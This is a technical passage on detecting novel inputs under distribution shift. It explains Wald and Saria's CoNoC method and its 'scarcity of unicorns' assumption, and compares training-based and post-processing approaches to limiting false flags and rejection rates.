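The proof for WOODS assumes that the ordinary part of the mixture still follows $P$. *Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) drops this assumption. Its motivating example is a Michigan hospital that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, had to switch off a tool for predicting sepsis because it raised too many alarms. The hospital had patients with a new disease, and its other patients had also changed, since at first only urgent cases came in.

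Let the new data follow $(1-\pi)P' + \pi Q$, where $P'$ is a changed version of $P$. Wald and Saria look for the rule that flags as much of the new data as possible while flagging at most a share $\beta$ of the old. Let $a$ be the share of the new data that the rule flags and $F'$ the share of $P'$ that it flags. The share of new inputs on which it is wrong is

$$(1-\pi)F' + \pi\,Q(\text{not flagged}) = \pi - a + 2(1-\pi)F'.$$

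The designer can measure $a$ but not $F'$. Raising $a$ reduces the error if $F'$ is sure to be small, so Wald and Saria assume that a rule that flags few inputs from $P$ also flags few from $P'$. They call this assumption the scarcity of unicorns. It holds exactly for $\beta = 0$ if $P'$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. Weighting requires $Q$ to be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, but with this method, a new category that never occurs under $P$ is the easiest kind to detect.

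The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects the number of false alarms. Suppose that 5% of the images at the road camera's new site show snowploughs, which do not appear in the training data, and that 40% of the ordinary images there are taken at night, compared with 2% in training. With $\beta = 2\%$, the rule can flag all the night images along with the snowploughs, so 38% of the site's images are false alarms. With $\beta = 0.1\%$, it can flag only a twentieth of the night images, and false alarms fall to 1.9%.

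Wald and Saria found that maximising the flagged share directly gave poor results, because it trains the network to label every new input as novel, including the ordinary ones. Their method, CoNoC, instead minimises false flags on the old data while requiring the network to flag at least a given share of the new data. It trains a model for each of several shares, then uses validation data to select the one that flags the most new inputs while flagging less than $\beta$ of the old ones. This selection step uses the counts directly, so it doesn't need a smooth substitute for them.

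CoNoC was tested on intensive-care records and on gene activity in single cells. Each run hid one diagnosis or cell type and changed the proportions of the others at random. The hidden category made up between 0.5% and 6% of the new data. CoNoC was compared with a classifier that separates old data from new and a method that weights inputs by an estimated density ratio. It had the highest AUROC in 12 of 15 runs on the hospital data and 6 of 8 on the cells. When the proportions of the known categories did not shift, CoNoC was no better than the other two methods.

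### Training compared with post-processing

The methods differ in what data they need and in which rate they control:

| Method | Data besides labelled inputs from $P$ | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Post-processing | Density ratios | Shifted acceptance, by weighted count |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | A sample from $Q$, or density ratios | Shifted acceptance or any other rate, by count |
| WOODS | A wild mixture | Smooth false rejection rate and classification loss |
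| SCONE | A wild mixture that may include altered known classes | The same, with an energy margin |
| CoNoC | Unlabelled new data | False flags on old data, by count when selecting a model |

Post-processing makes it easy to change the requirement. If $\delta$ changes, the designer searches for a new multiplier, and if the share of night images at the new site rises from 40% to 60%, the weights become 30 and about 0.41. If the limit is built into training, either change requires retraining the network. But training can also improve the features, which post-processing leaves unchanged.

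A network that satisfies the limit on its training data may not satisfy it on new data. In an extreme case, a network could memorise its 1,000 training inputs from $Q$ and decline all of them, yet answer half of new inputs from $Q$. Charusaie and Samadi argue that training methods for deferral do not necessarily generalise to unseen data, and give this as a reason for post-processing, where the designer fits only a few multipliers after training.

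The designer can also combine the two approaches by freezing the network after training and choosing the threshold on fresh inputs from $Q$, with the same margin as for choosing a multiplier. The resulting guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained or which substitute it used, but it covers only inputs from $Q$. The network may accept far more of the other OOD inputs it receives in use, as the WOODS results on house numbers show.

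These experiments provide little direct evidence of how close an achieved rate comes to its target. For their main results, WOODS and SCONE fix the false rejection rate at 5% after training, and SCONE does so on the test photographs themselves. CoNoC's main results use measures that do not depend on a threshold. Charusaie and Samadi compare constraint violations, but their experiments on COMPAS and the census data set ACSIncome test fairness constraints, not the OOD constraint.
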